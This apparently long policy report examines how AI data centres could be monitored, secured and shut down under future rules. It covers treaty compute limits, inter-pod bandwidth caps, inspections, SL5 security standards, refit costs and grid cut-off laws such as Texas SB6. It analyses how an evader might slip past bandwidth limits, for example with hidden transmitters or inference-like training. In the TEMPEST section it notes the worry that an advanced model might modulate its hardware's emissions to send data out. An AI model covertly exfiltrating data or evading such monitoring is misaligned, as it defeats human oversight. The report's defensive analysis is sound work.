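40,000 × 17 / 8 ≈ 85 kilobytes a second.

Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth. An evader could narrow the gap, since researchers have trained models whose pods exchange gradients 100 times less often, and others have compressed the gradients about 100-fold. If the two savings multiply, which is a rough assumption, training would need only about 13 megabytes a second. Scher and Thiergart's example limit of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) a second leaves room for inference but would slow even the evader's training about 100-fold.

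A limit this tight would inconvenience honest operators. Loading Llama 3.1 405B into a pod would take 75 days, so the proposal includes a switch that briefly restores full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours. Cameras and inspectors would confirm the switch's position. The link might still be too slow for images and video. The pod would also need radio shielding, because a hidden transmitter as fast as a 5G phone could carry hundreds of times more data than the permitted cable.

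An earlier proposal would have had manufacturers restrict each chip to a fixed set of partners, but Scher and Thiergart's version uses only networking equipment, so an operator can add it to an existing cluster. An operator can remove it just as easily, which is convenient if the rules are later relaxed but dangerous if a government decides to break them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds limits on bandwidth or delay in five of them.

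Rack-scale networks hide traffic from taps, but they may make a bandwidth limit easier to install. A 72-chip rack is already a pod of about the right size, and the links that need slowing are the replaceable ones that leave it. This is again an inference, and it would stop holding if manufacturers extended the fast network to many hundreds of chips, because a group that large could do serious training without using the slow links.

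A pod of 128 H100s could complete 10^24 operations in about 115 days if training achieved 40% of the chips' rated 8-bit speed, the share Scher and Thiergart use as an example. Meta reports using about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, which would take the same pod about 12 years. A 128-chip limit is therefore a strong barrier to training at that scale but a weak one to training at a fortieth of it. Because newer chips are faster, a limit on the number of chips allows more training with each generation.

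Changes in training methods could weaken the limit further. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers might use most of their training compute to generate data with existing models, which looks like inference and needs little bandwidth between pods. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, already works partly this way. I would therefore rely on bandwidth limits only alongside some other check on what the pods are doing.

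### How soon each method could be ready

| Method | Does it need new AI chips? | Estimated development time |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras on site | No | Available at once, given access (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Tap at the edge of the site | No | A few months for a small team to build a demonstration device (Cankaya and colleagues) |
| Taps between servers | No | Analysis of the data still unsolved (Baker and colleagues) |
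| Bandwidth limits between pods | No | Under 2 years (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Recognising approved work by its pattern | No | Under 2 years (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Secure processor and enclosure added to existing servers | No | 1–3 years (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Chips with stronger built-in security | Yes | 2–5 years, including time to replace older chips (Scher and Thiergart) |

These estimates are researchers' judgements rather than engineering schedules, and Petrie and Aarne's range for built-in hardware, 3.7 to 7.9 years, is much longer than the one in the last row. The estimates also depend on someone starting the work. Scher and Thiergart published theirs in November 2024, and in June 2026 Cankaya and colleagues were still calling for a first hardware demonstration of their tap. Still, most of the methods that don't need new chips could be ready within about three years of a decision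 to develop them, which is less than the wait for a grid connection in many places.

### Converting a site or moving its chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty that relies heavily on inspection. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility, a limit that a single 72-chip rack far exceeds. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 and, at the rate used above, would need about two and a half years to reach the ban's threshold.

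The owner of an existing site above the limit can therefore keep its chips working by converting the site into a monitored facility or by moving the chips to one. Conversion need not involve much new hardware at first, because Scher and colleagues would begin with inspectors who have continuing physical access to the chips. Better devices would later reduce the need for visits. Most large AI campuses could probably meet those terms if their owners and governments agreed to admit inspectors.

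Some sites would be harder to convert because of what else is housed there. Scher and Thiergart advise against housing AI chips with other power-hungry computing, which makes power readings ambiguous, or inside military installations, where a government would hesitate to admit foreign inspectors. They estimate that separating the chips from either would take one to two years. A planner can avoid the problem at almost no cost by giving the AI chips their own building, power meter and network connection.

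Trucks could move the chips at the remaining sites, but the racks would need as much power and liquid cooling at their destination as they had before, far more than an ordinary data centre provides. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If one in ten had to move, and each needed about a kilowatt, the receiving sites would need about 2 gigawatts. That is equivalent to two very large campuses, with the construction time and wait for grid connections they involve. The one-in-ten share is an illustration, as nobody seems to have estimated how many chips would have to move.

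Receiving sites could free some power by switching off their oldest chips, which do less work for each unit of electricity. Otherwise the surplus hardware would have to sit in monitored storage. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the draft requires this kind of fallback, in which the operator powers off hardware when inspectors cannot get enough assurance about what it is doing, and inspectors keep checking that it stays off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard complete shutdown as a reliable last resort because an operator can cut power to a whole facility from one point.

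An existing cluster can therefore nearly always comply in the narrow sense by shutting down. But by the estimate used earlier for idle hardware, 2 gigawatts of idle chips would lose about $1.25 billion in value every month. Owners facing such losses would lobby hard against the treaty, and governments might refuse to sign it. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that reliable monitoring would raise political support by letting permitted work continue. The risk that early design choices will foreclose later safety requirements is mostly political here, and it grows with the share of chips that nobody can inspect in place.

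The rule also works only for chips that officials can find. Using public sources, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. It matched just 15% of the total to particular facilities, though it searched only for large sites. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Governments could find more with sales records, inspections and informants, but they would still be least likely to know about the small, scattered sites whose chips would most need to move.

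To make relocation a real option, a government would need a very large amount of hall space with power and cooling ready before the treaty took effect. No commercial operator has a reason to leave that space empty while customers are waiting for capacity.

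## Security Level 5: requirements that have to be built into the site

Protection against a foreign intelligence service is harder to add to a finished data centre than inspections are, because part of it lies in the walls, the wiring and the chips. Inspections can start as soon as the owner admits the inspectors. A spy would mostly want the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it.

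In 2024 the research institute RAND defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker a system should withstand. Level 1 should stop amateurs, Level 2 professional but opportunistic attackers, and Level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should stop most ordinary operations by leading state hackers, and Level 5 (SL5) might stop even their top-priority ones. Sella Nevo, who was first author on RAND's report, wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could make full use of a frontier model while defending it against such operations.

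The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach Level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to do so within six months of deciding to. In version 0.1 of its voluntary draft standard, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, 2026) concentrate on requirements with long lead times, which they say "cannot be retrofitted on short notice". They assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. They mainly have in mind a company whose models do much of its AI research, so that its most valuable work happens internally.

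### Walls, shielding and racks

The draft's requirements for buildings borrow from Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), the US standard since 2010 for rooms where agencies handle secret intelligence. Thiergart and colleagues call such a space a Red Zone and want every machine with a network path to protected information inside one. The walls, floor and ceiling have to form an unbroken barrier that also muffles sound. Every entrance needs a mantrap, a small lobby with two interlocking doors. Pipes, ducts and cables have to pass through the barrier without weakening it. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes where protected material is not locked away. That presumably includes a running computer hall, so a remote campus would need its own guards.

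An owner could add mantraps, alarms and guards to a working building without much trouble, but adding the barrier would be far more disruptive. Crews would have to reach the floor under loaded racks and the ceiling above them, then reseal the openings for every cooling pipe and power conductor. They would probably have to empty the hall, at least one section at a time. The best time would be between chip generations, when the owner would be removing the old racks anyway.

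Changing currents in a computer give off faint radio waves, and a skilled listener can sometimes reconstruct data from them or from fluctuations on the power line. Governments call the defences against this TEMPEST. In a Red Zone, these defences include a conducting layer around the whole space, power-supply filters, and a ban on wireless devices. Thiergart and colleagues also worry that an advanced model might vary its own hardware's emissions to send messages out.

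Ordinary data halls are unlikely to have this protection. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that current data-centre standards rarely recommend enough of it outside classified settings. Adding it later is fiddly because even small gaps can leak signals. A 10 gigahertz signal, for example, can leak strongly through an unsealed slot 1.5 cm long, which is half its wavelength.

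Racks that process the most sensitive models need a second shield of their own, which has to weaken signals by 100 decibels at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. The decibel scale is logarithmic, so the power that escapes is

10^(−100/10) = 10^(−10),

or one ten-billionth of the original. Owners replace racks far more often than walls, so they could order shielded ones next time. The floor would have to bear the extra weight, the aisles would need room for bulkier cabinets, and the cooling would have to work in a sealed enclosure.

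A data centre can apparently be built securely and still allow frequent hardware replacement. ORNL's *Government Computing Facility* describes a classified data centre that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee plans to build to ICD 705 from the start. It will have about 329,000 square feet of floor space and 70 to 100 megawatts of power and cooling. The computer halls will be on the upper level, with mechanical and electrical equipment below, so that the laboratory can upgrade its computers over time. A one-gigawatt AI campus would need as much power as 10 to 14 of these buildings.

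### A network with no outside connection

The draft requires an air gap, meaning that nothing connects the network to the outside world. An engineer can disconnect a data centre from the internet in an afternoon, but replacing everything the connection was used for takes much longer.

Researchers in a San Francisco office could still use an SL5 network if the office were a Red Zone too. The link between the sites would need at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product would not expose the traffic. New training data would have to wait in a physically separate staging area while software and people screened it for hidden attacks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available screening cannot stop a sophisticated attacker.

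Staffing is another constraint. Only people with the highest of the draft's five clearance levels could enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorised people would have to be present at all times. Anyone else, including a supplier's technician, would need a continuous escort. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in large AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, so a site would need many escorts and would have to recruit and vet them before it switched to SL5.

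The biggest change for most companies would be to the services they offer the public. Guo and Tomlinson describe a typical AI data centre as having a gateway that receives requests from outside and returns answers. An SL5 network has no such gateway. A company that trains its best models in the same halls it uses to serve customers would have to separate the two, and could no longer offer the protected models over the internet.

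### A speed limit on data leaving the site

Within the SL5 network, the machines that handle weights directly sit in "weight enclaves". Hardware at the edge of each enclave caps the speed of outgoing data, so that even a thief whom nobody notices would need too long to copy a model. If the weights occupy M bytes and the link carries b bytes a second, copying them takes

t = M/b.

Thiergart and colleagues have not yet set a value for b. For Llama 3.1 405B, the model in the earlier example, M is 810 gigabytes. To make copying take a year, the limit would have to be

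810 gigabytes / 31.5 million seconds ≈ 26 kilobytes a second.

At 17 bits per token, that is enough for about 12,000 tokens a second, or roughly 240 people each receiving 50. A research team could work within this limit. The limit rises in proportion to the size of the model, though a thief who compressed the weights could steal them in less time. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or by summarising results before they leave the enclave.

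The device that enforces the limit goes on a cable, so an owner could add it later. Drawing the boundary later could take more work. If research machines, storage and model servers share one fast network, technicians would have to regroup and recable them so that only a few links crossed the boundary. An operator who groups the machines that hold weights from the start avoids most of that work at little cost.

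### Why a model has to stay in one facility

Each weight enclave has to be in a single facility. A company may have several enclaves but may not connect them directly by network, and it has to use encrypted drives for any transfer too large for the speed limit.

This conflicts with one way around local power shortages. Guo and Tomlinson give the example of Microsoft, which builds data centres in different places and connects them with dedicated fibre to train a model together almost in real time. They treat the long-distance links as a security threat because attackers could intercept the traffic, but do not propose forbidding them.

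The conflict is hard to avoid because the gradients that sites exchange during training contain one number for each parameter, so a full set is about as large as the model. If the speed limit makes stealing the weights take a year, sending one set of gradients also takes a year, and ordinary training sends a set every few seconds. The 100-fold compression mentioned earlier only reduces the year to a little under four days. Raising the limit to let gradients through would speed up theft by the same factor.

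A pocket-sized drive can hold 810 gigabytes, but delivering it is slow. At Llama's 6.2 seconds per batch, a daily courier would replace about 14,000 exchanges with one, a far larger reduction than the 100-fold one researchers have achieved. Thiergart and colleagues suggest one speculative solution, a form of reinforcement learning that synchronises the sites once a day.

One open question in the draft is whether anyone can secure long-distance links against the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in series. If so, the task force could presumably relax the rule; otherwise, companies may be unable to train protected models across distant sites. The rule does seem to allow an enclave to span neighbouring buildings, because the draft describes hardened, alarmed conduits for traffic between them.

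Of all the draft's requirements, this is the one that some owners' existing sites come closest to ruling out. Suppose a company has five 200-megawatt sites in different states. It could turn each site into an enclave and run finished models in all five. But to train one protected model on a full gigawatt, it would need a gigawatt in one place, which could mean another long wait for a grid connection. A competitor with a single gigawatt campus would not have this problem. Both companies probably chose their sites for the electricity and gave little thought to espionage.

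### Accelerators that do not trust the host

Every AI server contains ordinary processors, known as the host, which pass data to the accelerators and can normally read their memory. An attacker who takes over the host may therefore be able to copy the weights. Under the draft, the accelerator would control access instead:

1. The data arrive at the accelerator encrypted.
2. The accelerator shuts the host out of part of its memory.
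3. It decrypts the data there and does the computation.
4. It encrypts the results, and only then lets the host back in.

Even an administrator with full control of the host could not override this protection. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips offer only part of it, because their memory isolation depends on a protected area inside the host processor. Commercial designs also do not aim to stop an attacker who physically opens the hardware, whereas SL5 accelerators would have to resist tampering wherever data are unencrypted.

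Most of the missing protection has to be built into the chips themselves, so Thiergart and colleagues advise buyers to give chip makers their requirements during the design phase. Buyers who ask later have to wait for a later generation of chips.

The accelerators would also have to encrypt everything they send to each other, which would create the problem for network taps described earlier. Foreign inspectors would need an escort wherever they went. In other ways an SL5 site would be easier to inspect, because few cables would leave it and its shielding would block signals from hidden radio transmitters, which could otherwise bypass a bandwidth limit. A government that may want both secrecy and inspection should therefore work out how to combine them before construction begins.

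### How much could an owner add in six months?

Thiergart and colleagues give no costs or construction times for their claim about retrofits. The claim can reasonably be tested against the task force's own goal of switching to SL5 within six months. The judgements below are inferences from what each job involves and the lead times given earlier.

| Requirement | Slowest part of adding it later | Possible in six months? |
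|---|---|---|
| Secure construction | Sealing the floor, ceiling and pipe openings of a hall in use | Unlikely in a large hall |
| Shielding of the hall | Closing small gaps and filtering the power supply | Unlikely in a large hall |
| Shielded racks | Obtaining racks that the floor and cooling can support | Perhaps for a few |
| No outside connection | Secure offices, staging areas and vetted staff | Only the disconnection itself |
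| One facility per enclave | A large enough grid connection, up to 5–10 years | Only if the site is already big enough |
| Limit on outbound data | Regrouping machines behind a few links | Probably |
| Memory protection without the host | New chip designs, 1–4 years | Only if suitable chips are on sale |

The claim therefore holds for the complete set of requirements, though an owner could add a few of them quickly. But the supply of accelerators may delay SL5 more than the walls do. The draft lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time, and an owner who has to wait two years for chips could convert a building in that time. Owners therefore have a strong reason to talk to chip makers now, and less reason than the draft implies to finish every wall to the full standard today.

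Converting a building also means losing computing time. Suppose a conversion closed a one-gigawatt site for 12 months, which is only a guess. At the rate used earlier, the idle hardware would lose $7.5 billion in value, more than half of the $14 billion that Epoch AI gives for everything except the computing hardware. If spending 1% of that $14 billion, or $140 million, on preparation halved the closure, it would save $3.75 billion. Before discounting, the preparation would be worth its cost if the chance of needing the conversion exceeded about 4%. An owner who converted one hall at a time as its racks were retired would lose much less, and so would have less reason to prepare.

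*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), also concludes that building security in from the start is simpler, cheaper and sometimes necessary. Guo and Tomlinson agree that early attention to security makes later fixes cheaper, but they don't estimate the saving. Nevo expects full-scale SL5 facilities to cost tens of billions of dollars. An ordinary one-gigawatt site already costs about $44 billion, so the share spent on security can't be worked out from Nevo's figure. Nevo also recommends that the US government study which existing facilities it could retrofit, so this was apparently still unknown at the time.

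Some owners could move a trained model to a secure facility instead of converting the site where they trained it. Nevo proposes small government pilot facilities that would run models without training them. In an emergency, these could also house a model whose importance becomes clear only after training. Moving the weights there would be easy, and the building could be far smaller than a training campus. But the move would not help if the weights had already been stolen, and the company would still have nowhere secure to train its next model.

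Companies have limited reason to pay for any of this on their own. Nevo argues that a company bears only part of the harm if a foreign state steals or sabotages its model, and that a company that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that do not. When Nevo wrote, Google DeepMind planned only Level 2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. According to Nevo, OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

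Security executives from OpenAI and Anthropic have since contributed to the SL5 draft, though Thiergart and colleagues caution that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it. They also concede that some requirements depart significantly from current practice, and ask companies to suggest ways to make them more workable.

### Guidance for computers before guidance for buildings

US government guidance has started with computing equipment, the part of a data centre that owners replace soonest. The White House's AI Action Plan called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres, and Guo and Tomlinson published a draft, NIST SP 800-239, on 27 July 2026, with comments due by 25 September. The draft covers only the computing equipment. A separate project for the building also has to deal with the site perimeter, the supply chain and the staff.

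SP 800-239 analyses threats and makes basic recommendations, so it is not yet binding. However, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a law firm's alert from August 2026, suggests that federal purchasing rules and commercial practice may come to reflect it.

Developers are meanwhile choosing sites and pouring floors. Guidance on accelerators that arrives four years late misses roughly one generation of frontier hardware, but buildings that go up during a four-year delay in guidance on walls may stay in use for 25 years and house about six generations. The order of publication is therefore unfortunate, although NIST may have begun where it had the most material, since Guo and Tomlinson build on security guidance it had already written for scientific supercomputers.

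Work on standards for buildings is under way, however. A two-day NIST workshop in July 2026 included a session on construction and physical security (NIST, 2026). Luis Cosio of the SL5 Task Force presented "AI705", an adaptation of ICD 705 for frontier AI data centres, and a RAND researcher presented a standard for Level 3. ICD 705 is public, so developers who want to prepare can start from it.

Even the one draft that puts long-lived parts first still lacks the AI-specific details an architect needs before the design freeze. In the March version, Thiergart and colleagues had not yet decided how strong rack shielding must be, whether a weight enclave needs its own rack, room or building, or how far secure areas must have separate power and cooling.

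It is also unsettled who should certify the buildings. The draft lets a company's own security chief approve them, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether that gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. If a government later required its own accreditation, a company-approved site might need more work. A developer can still prepare for most of the likely requirements by leaving space around the computer halls, bringing pipes and cables in through a few accessible openings, and allowing for heavier racks.

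## Cooling and power: what it takes to refit a working data centre

Owners of older data centres are already strengthening floors, laying pipes and replacing racks because AI chips give off more heat than air can easily carry away. This is much of the work that a security refit would involve. No safety rule required these projects, but they are evidence of what it takes to change a working building.

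### What liquid cooling changes

Ordinary data centres blow cold air through their racks. To remove heat at a rate Q, air or liquid has to flow at a volume per second of

F = Q/(C × ΔT),

where C is the heat that a cubic metre absorbs per degree of warming, and ΔT is how much it warms on the way through. Take a 100-kilowatt rack and a rise of 10 degrees. Air absorbs about 1.2 kilojoules per cubic metre per degree, so the rack needs 8.3 cubic metres a second, enough to fill a small room every three or four seconds. Water absorbs about 4,180 kilojoules, so 2.4 litres a second is enough.

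According to ASHRAE's *Retrofit & Modernization Strategies*, owners should not rely on air alone to cool racks that draw more than about 50 kilowatts. A refit adds pipes, often under the raised floor, and coolant distribution units, which pump liquid through the racks and transfer its heat to the building's water through a heat exchanger. ASHRAE reports that the newest chips can be cooled with liquid as warm as 45°C, so in many climates outdoor air can cool the liquid without chillers.

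The owner can keep the building, the grid connection and much of the old air cooling, which is still needed because memory, power supplies and network equipment release 10–30% of the heat into the air.

The wiring usually has to change as well. A rack that draws power P from a three-phase supply at voltage V needs a current of about

I = P/(√3 × V).

A 120-kilowatt rack draws 333 amps at 208 volts, a common level in older American halls, but only 167 amps at 415 volts, so the higher voltage needs far less copper. AI chips tend to work in step, and can briefly draw up to 50% more than their rated power. Owners can absorb these surges with batteries or capacitors near the racks, or install larger equipment all the way back to the generators.

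Several institutions have completed such conversions. Los Alamos National Laboratory switched a computing facility that opened in 2001 from air to warm-water cooling, Jim Lujan told Federal News Network. The Better Buildings Solution Center's *Oak Ridge National Lab (ORNL)* describes a building-wide refit, begun in 2015, for a 13-megawatt supercomputer. *Demonstration of Low-Cost Data Center Liquid Cooling* (Branton, Earni and Greenberg, 2024) reports that a cooling system that fits existing servers succeeded in trials at two full-scale California data centres.

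Refitting a working data centre is technically feasible, but ASHRAE warns that AI refits often fail because staff have to learn unfamiliar procedures while the site keeps running. Building drawings are also often out of date, so crews should trace every circuit and pipe before designing the refit. A security refit would face the same problems.

### What a refit costs

Trade publications often put the cost at $4 million to $8 million per megawatt, excluding computing hardware. RCR Wireless' *Here's what you need to future-proof your AI-ready data center* repeats the range without citing a source. The range seems to come from Wyatt Mayham, head of the consultancy Northwest AI Consulting. GIXtools' *Moving AI workloads off the cloud?*, a repost of a Network World article, quotes him but doesn't explain how he reached it.

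STL Partners' *The retrofitting roadmap* gives a much lower figure of about $2 million per megawatt, based partly on interviews with eight people in the industry. The cooling manufacturer Airedale, which benefits when owners refit, commissioned the report. The figure leaves out lost rent, the cost of moving customers' work, and other disruption costs.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *NNSA Administrator Hruby dedicates LLNL's new Emergency Operations Center* describes a $100 million upgrade that raised a computing centre's power supply from 45 to 85 megawatts and nearly tripled its water cooling, at roughly $2.5 million for each megawatt added. Crews did the main work beside the building, so this expansion was probably easier than converting halls in use.

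The Los Alamos upgrade added 5,200 tons of cooling, according to the US nuclear weapons agency (NNSA, 2021). A ton of cooling removes about 3.5 kilowatts, so the upgrade added about 18 megawatts. The Next Platform reports a projected cost of around $100 million in 2018, and the agency says the project finished $20 million under budget. If the projection became the budget, the laboratory paid about $4.4 million per megawatt. Mayham's range is therefore plausible, at least for a difficult site, but neither project closely resembles a commercial refit.

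| Option for a 100-megawatt site | Cost per megawatt | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Refit, STL Partners | About $2 million | $200 million |
| Refit, Mayham | $4–8 million | $400–800 million |
| New building, Everett Thompson of WiredRE, in the same article as Mayham | $11–15 million | $1.1–1.5 billion |
| New site, Epoch AI | $14 million | $1.4 billion |

None of these totals includes computing hardware, which would cost another $3 billion at Epoch AI's rate.

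Lost rent can bring the cost of a refit much closer to that of a new building. STL Partners' *The hidden economics of liquid-cooled data centre retrofits* assumes that air-cooled space rents for $180 per kilowatt per month, or $18 million a month for the whole site. RCR Wireless reports that an upgrade can take up to 18 months. If the whole site closed for that long, the owner would lose $324 million, more than STL's figure for the entire construction cost. Adding this loss to the top of Mayham's range gives about $1.1 billion, the same as the cheapest new building. Owners can reduce the loss by converting one hall at a time.

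Some sites can't take the new equipment at any sensible price. A liquid-cooled rack can weigh more than 1,800 kilograms, and steel plates and extra supports can strengthen a raised floor only so far. Mayham has seen projects cancelled because the floor was too weak or the site could not get a suitable grid connection. STL finds that a new building is often the better choice where power is easy to obtain. An existing grid connection may justify an expensive refit if power is scarce.

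An owner who refits a hall this year may have to refit it again, since ASHRAE expects one-megawatt racks soon. Such a rack would draw 20,000 amps at the roughly 50 volts that many racks now use internally, but 1,250 amps at 800 volts. ASHRAE therefore recommends planning for 800-volt direct current.

Owners accept these costs because customers pay more for liquid-cooled space. In STL's model of a 60-megawatt site with a signed tenant, the refit breaks even if rents rise by about 15% and becomes attractive at about 25%. Without a tenant, those thresholds rise to 28% and 47%. At the rent above, a 25% increase would add $54 million a year to a 100-megawatt site's income. A safety refit would add little or nothing unless customers wanted the extra protection. The cooling projects therefore show that owners can refit a working site, but not that they would do so voluntarily for safety.

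A cooling refit empties halls just as a change of chip generation does, so it probably gives owners another chance to seal a floor or add remotely controlled switches at lower cost. To do this, they need to know before the work starts what to install.

### Enclosures have to release heat and admit technicians

Tamper-resistant enclosures and shielded racks are meant to be closed, but the AI chips inside still need cooling. Liquid cooling removes most of the heat. In a 120-kilowatt rack, the 10–30% that goes into the air amounts to 12–36 kilowatts, which is more than a whole rack produces in a traditional hall. By the formula above, removing it takes 1 to 3 cubic metres of air a second.

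A designer could put a second heat exchanger inside the enclosure to transfer that heat to the liquid, but this would add bulk and more parts that can fail. Alternatively, the enclosure could let air through while keeping radio signals in. Shielded rooms do this with vents made of narrow metal tubes. A signal whose wavelength is much larger than the tube's width fades by roughly 30 decibels for each tube width it travels, so a tube 5 millimetres wide and 17 millimetres long weakens a 10-gigahertz signal by about 100 decibels. Thousands of tubes side by side leak more than a single tube, so designers would make them longer.

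Optical fibre can carry data out through a similar tube, but a copper power cable can also carry stray signals out, so it needs a filter that can handle the rack's full current. A pipe full of water lets longer radio waves through than an empty one of the same width, though the water also absorbs some of the signal. Designers may therefore have to split the flow among narrower metal tubes, which makes the pumps work harder.

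Each of these techniques is familiar, but combining them may be harder in a rack of 100 kilowatts or more. The amount of heat is a documented constraint. It plausibly makes such a rack difficult to seal, but this would have to be tested.

Repairs would add to the inspectors' work. At 100 kilowatts and 18 trays per rack, a 100-megawatt site has 18,000 trays. If technicians opened each tray once a year, which is a guess, they would break and replace about 50 seals a day. At half an hour per seal, supervising them would take about 25 hours of inspectors' time a day, enough to occupy a handful of inspectors. Designers could reduce this work by placing valves and hose connections outside the sealed part, and by letting technicians swap out a whole tray and repair it in a secure workshop. Both changes are much easier to make before the design freeze.

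### Where an emergency switch has to go

A data centre has batteries and diesel generators, so its computers may keep running for hours or days after someone disconnects it from the grid.

A dependable shut-off has to cut the power between the backup equipment and the racks, or disconnect every source at once. An operator who controls all the sources can do either. A utility controls only the grid supply. If a site generates all its own electricity, the utility can't cut its power, and a government would need the operator's cooperation or have to interrupt the fuel supply.

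The order in which power is cut also matters, because chips that keep running after their pumps stop will overheat quickly. According to RCR Wireless, most older cooling systems have no battery backup for pumps or fans, so cutting the general supply while batteries still feed the chips could damage the chips. Modern chips normally slow down or stop when they get too hot, however.

A designer can prepare for this fairly cheaply by putting the accelerators on separate circuits from the pumps, door locks, cameras and storage, and by fitting those circuits with remotely controlled breakers. Adding them later means rewiring the halls. The need for this design is inferred from how backup power works, since no existing rule seems to require this kind of AI shut-off.

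Suddenly switching off a very large site can also endanger the grid, which must constantly balance supply and demand. In July 2026 the Texas utility commission adopted "ride-through" rules, which are meant to keep data centres connected during brief disturbances. According to Webb (2026), in *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*, the rules aim to avoid cascading outages. A commission employee quoted by DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC approves 'ride-through' rules for data centers*, said the danger grows with each large computing site. An emergency shut-off for AI would therefore probably have to reduce power gradually or follow a procedure agreed with the grid operator, unless even a short delay was too dangerous.

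### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas already requires new data centres to be ready to have their power cut off, though for a different purpose. Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, is meant to keep the grid reliable as large new users connect. When supply runs short, ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, orders utilities to disconnect some customers to prevent a wider collapse, a step called firm load shed.

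The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* requires utilities to have a procedure for cutting off each covered customer in such an emergency, and to install any necessary equipment before the customer connects. The requirement applies to customers that connect after 31 December 2025 and take power at transmission voltage, the high voltage used on long-distance lines. Critical industrial customers and critical natural gas facilities are exempt.

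This duty has no minimum size. The bill's 75-megawatt threshold applies to other provisions, as slides from the Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025) and law firm Butler Snow's alert *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation* also indicate.

| Provision | Which customers | What happens | Sites connected before 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off capability | New transmission-voltage loads of any size, with the exemptions above | The utility can cut the grid supply during firm load shed | Exempt |
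| Orders to customers with backup | New or expanded connections above 75 megawatts, or a lower threshold set by the commission, with backup for at least half of demand | The customer runs its backup or reduces its demand | Exempt unless they expand |
| Paid reductions | Volunteers of at least 75 megawatts | The customer reduces demand after at least 24 hours' notice | Apparently eligible |

Under the second provision, a data centre can meet the grid's needs by switching to diesel and keep its chips running, so the bill is far from an AI shut-off. Air-pollution limits still apply to the generators, but their purpose is to protect the public from fumes. The bill also gives nobody the power to cut off a site because of what its computers are doing.

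On-site generation weakens the parallel further, because the cut-off duty applies to customers of a utility and a site with no grid connection appears to fall outside it. The bill does let the commission impose conditions when a new data centre is sited beside an existing power plant. Wilden (2026), in *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*, reports that a July order required one such site to reduce its demand rapidly in grid emergencies.

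The bill shows that a legislature can make a shut-off capability a condition of connecting to the grid, when the equipment is easiest to install and the owner badly wants approval. A future AI rule could impose requirements at the same point. The commission's staff have drafted a standard connection contract that provides for audits by ERCOT and the commission, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. Such a contract could plausibly include further duties if lawmakers authorised them.

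Even for new sites, the state has softened its rules. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the commission dropped a proposed non-refundable fee and extended some deadlines. Elsewhere, the authority to impose such rules is less clear. Federal regulators recently blocked a plan by PJM, the grid operator for much of the Midwest and East Coast, that could have cut off large new users first in an emergency. Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* reports that the regulators left that choice to the states.

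Senate Bill 6 sets no date by which older Texas sites must add the cut-off equipment, so a data centre that connected in December 2025 can operate without it indefinitely. This exemption may matter little for the grid, because so much new demand is still waiting to connect. By August 2026 the queue held more than 1,800 projects, about 90% of them data centres, with a potential demand of 474 gigawatts. Many will never go ahead, but by September ERCOT had provisionally placed 66 gigawatts in its top tier, compared with a record peak for the state of just over 90. An AI safety rule might not be able to exempt older sites so easily, because a single one could house a dangerous model.

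## Power plants: strict rules for new units, exemptions for old ones

Senate Bill 6 is too recent to show what the owners of exempt sites will do over the coming decades. The US Clean Air Act has held new power plants to stricter limits than old ones since the 1970s, and economists have studied the results for more than 40 years. Their work is the main evidence on how partial regulation affects long-lived equipment, though it applies to AI data centres only by analogy.

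### The limits and the exemption

Most of the studies concern sulphur dioxide, a gas released by burning coal. It damages lungs and contributes to acid rain. A plant's owner can reduce these emissions by buying low-sulphur coal or by installing a scrubber, which removes 50–98% of the gas from the exhaust.

*Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) traces how the federal limits developed. Under the 1970 Act, large boilers whose construction began after 1971 could emit no more than 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat. In 1977 Congress added New Source Review, a permit process that also required large new coal boilers to remove up to 90% of the sulphur dioxide their coal would otherwise release. In practice, this meant installing a scrubber. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated in 2003 that a scrubber for a 100-megawatt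 boiler cost $25 million to $150 million, plus $0.8 million to $2 million a year to run.

Existing boilers were exempt from these federal limits unless their owners made a "major modification" that increased emissions. States could set their own limits for old boilers, but these were generally looser.

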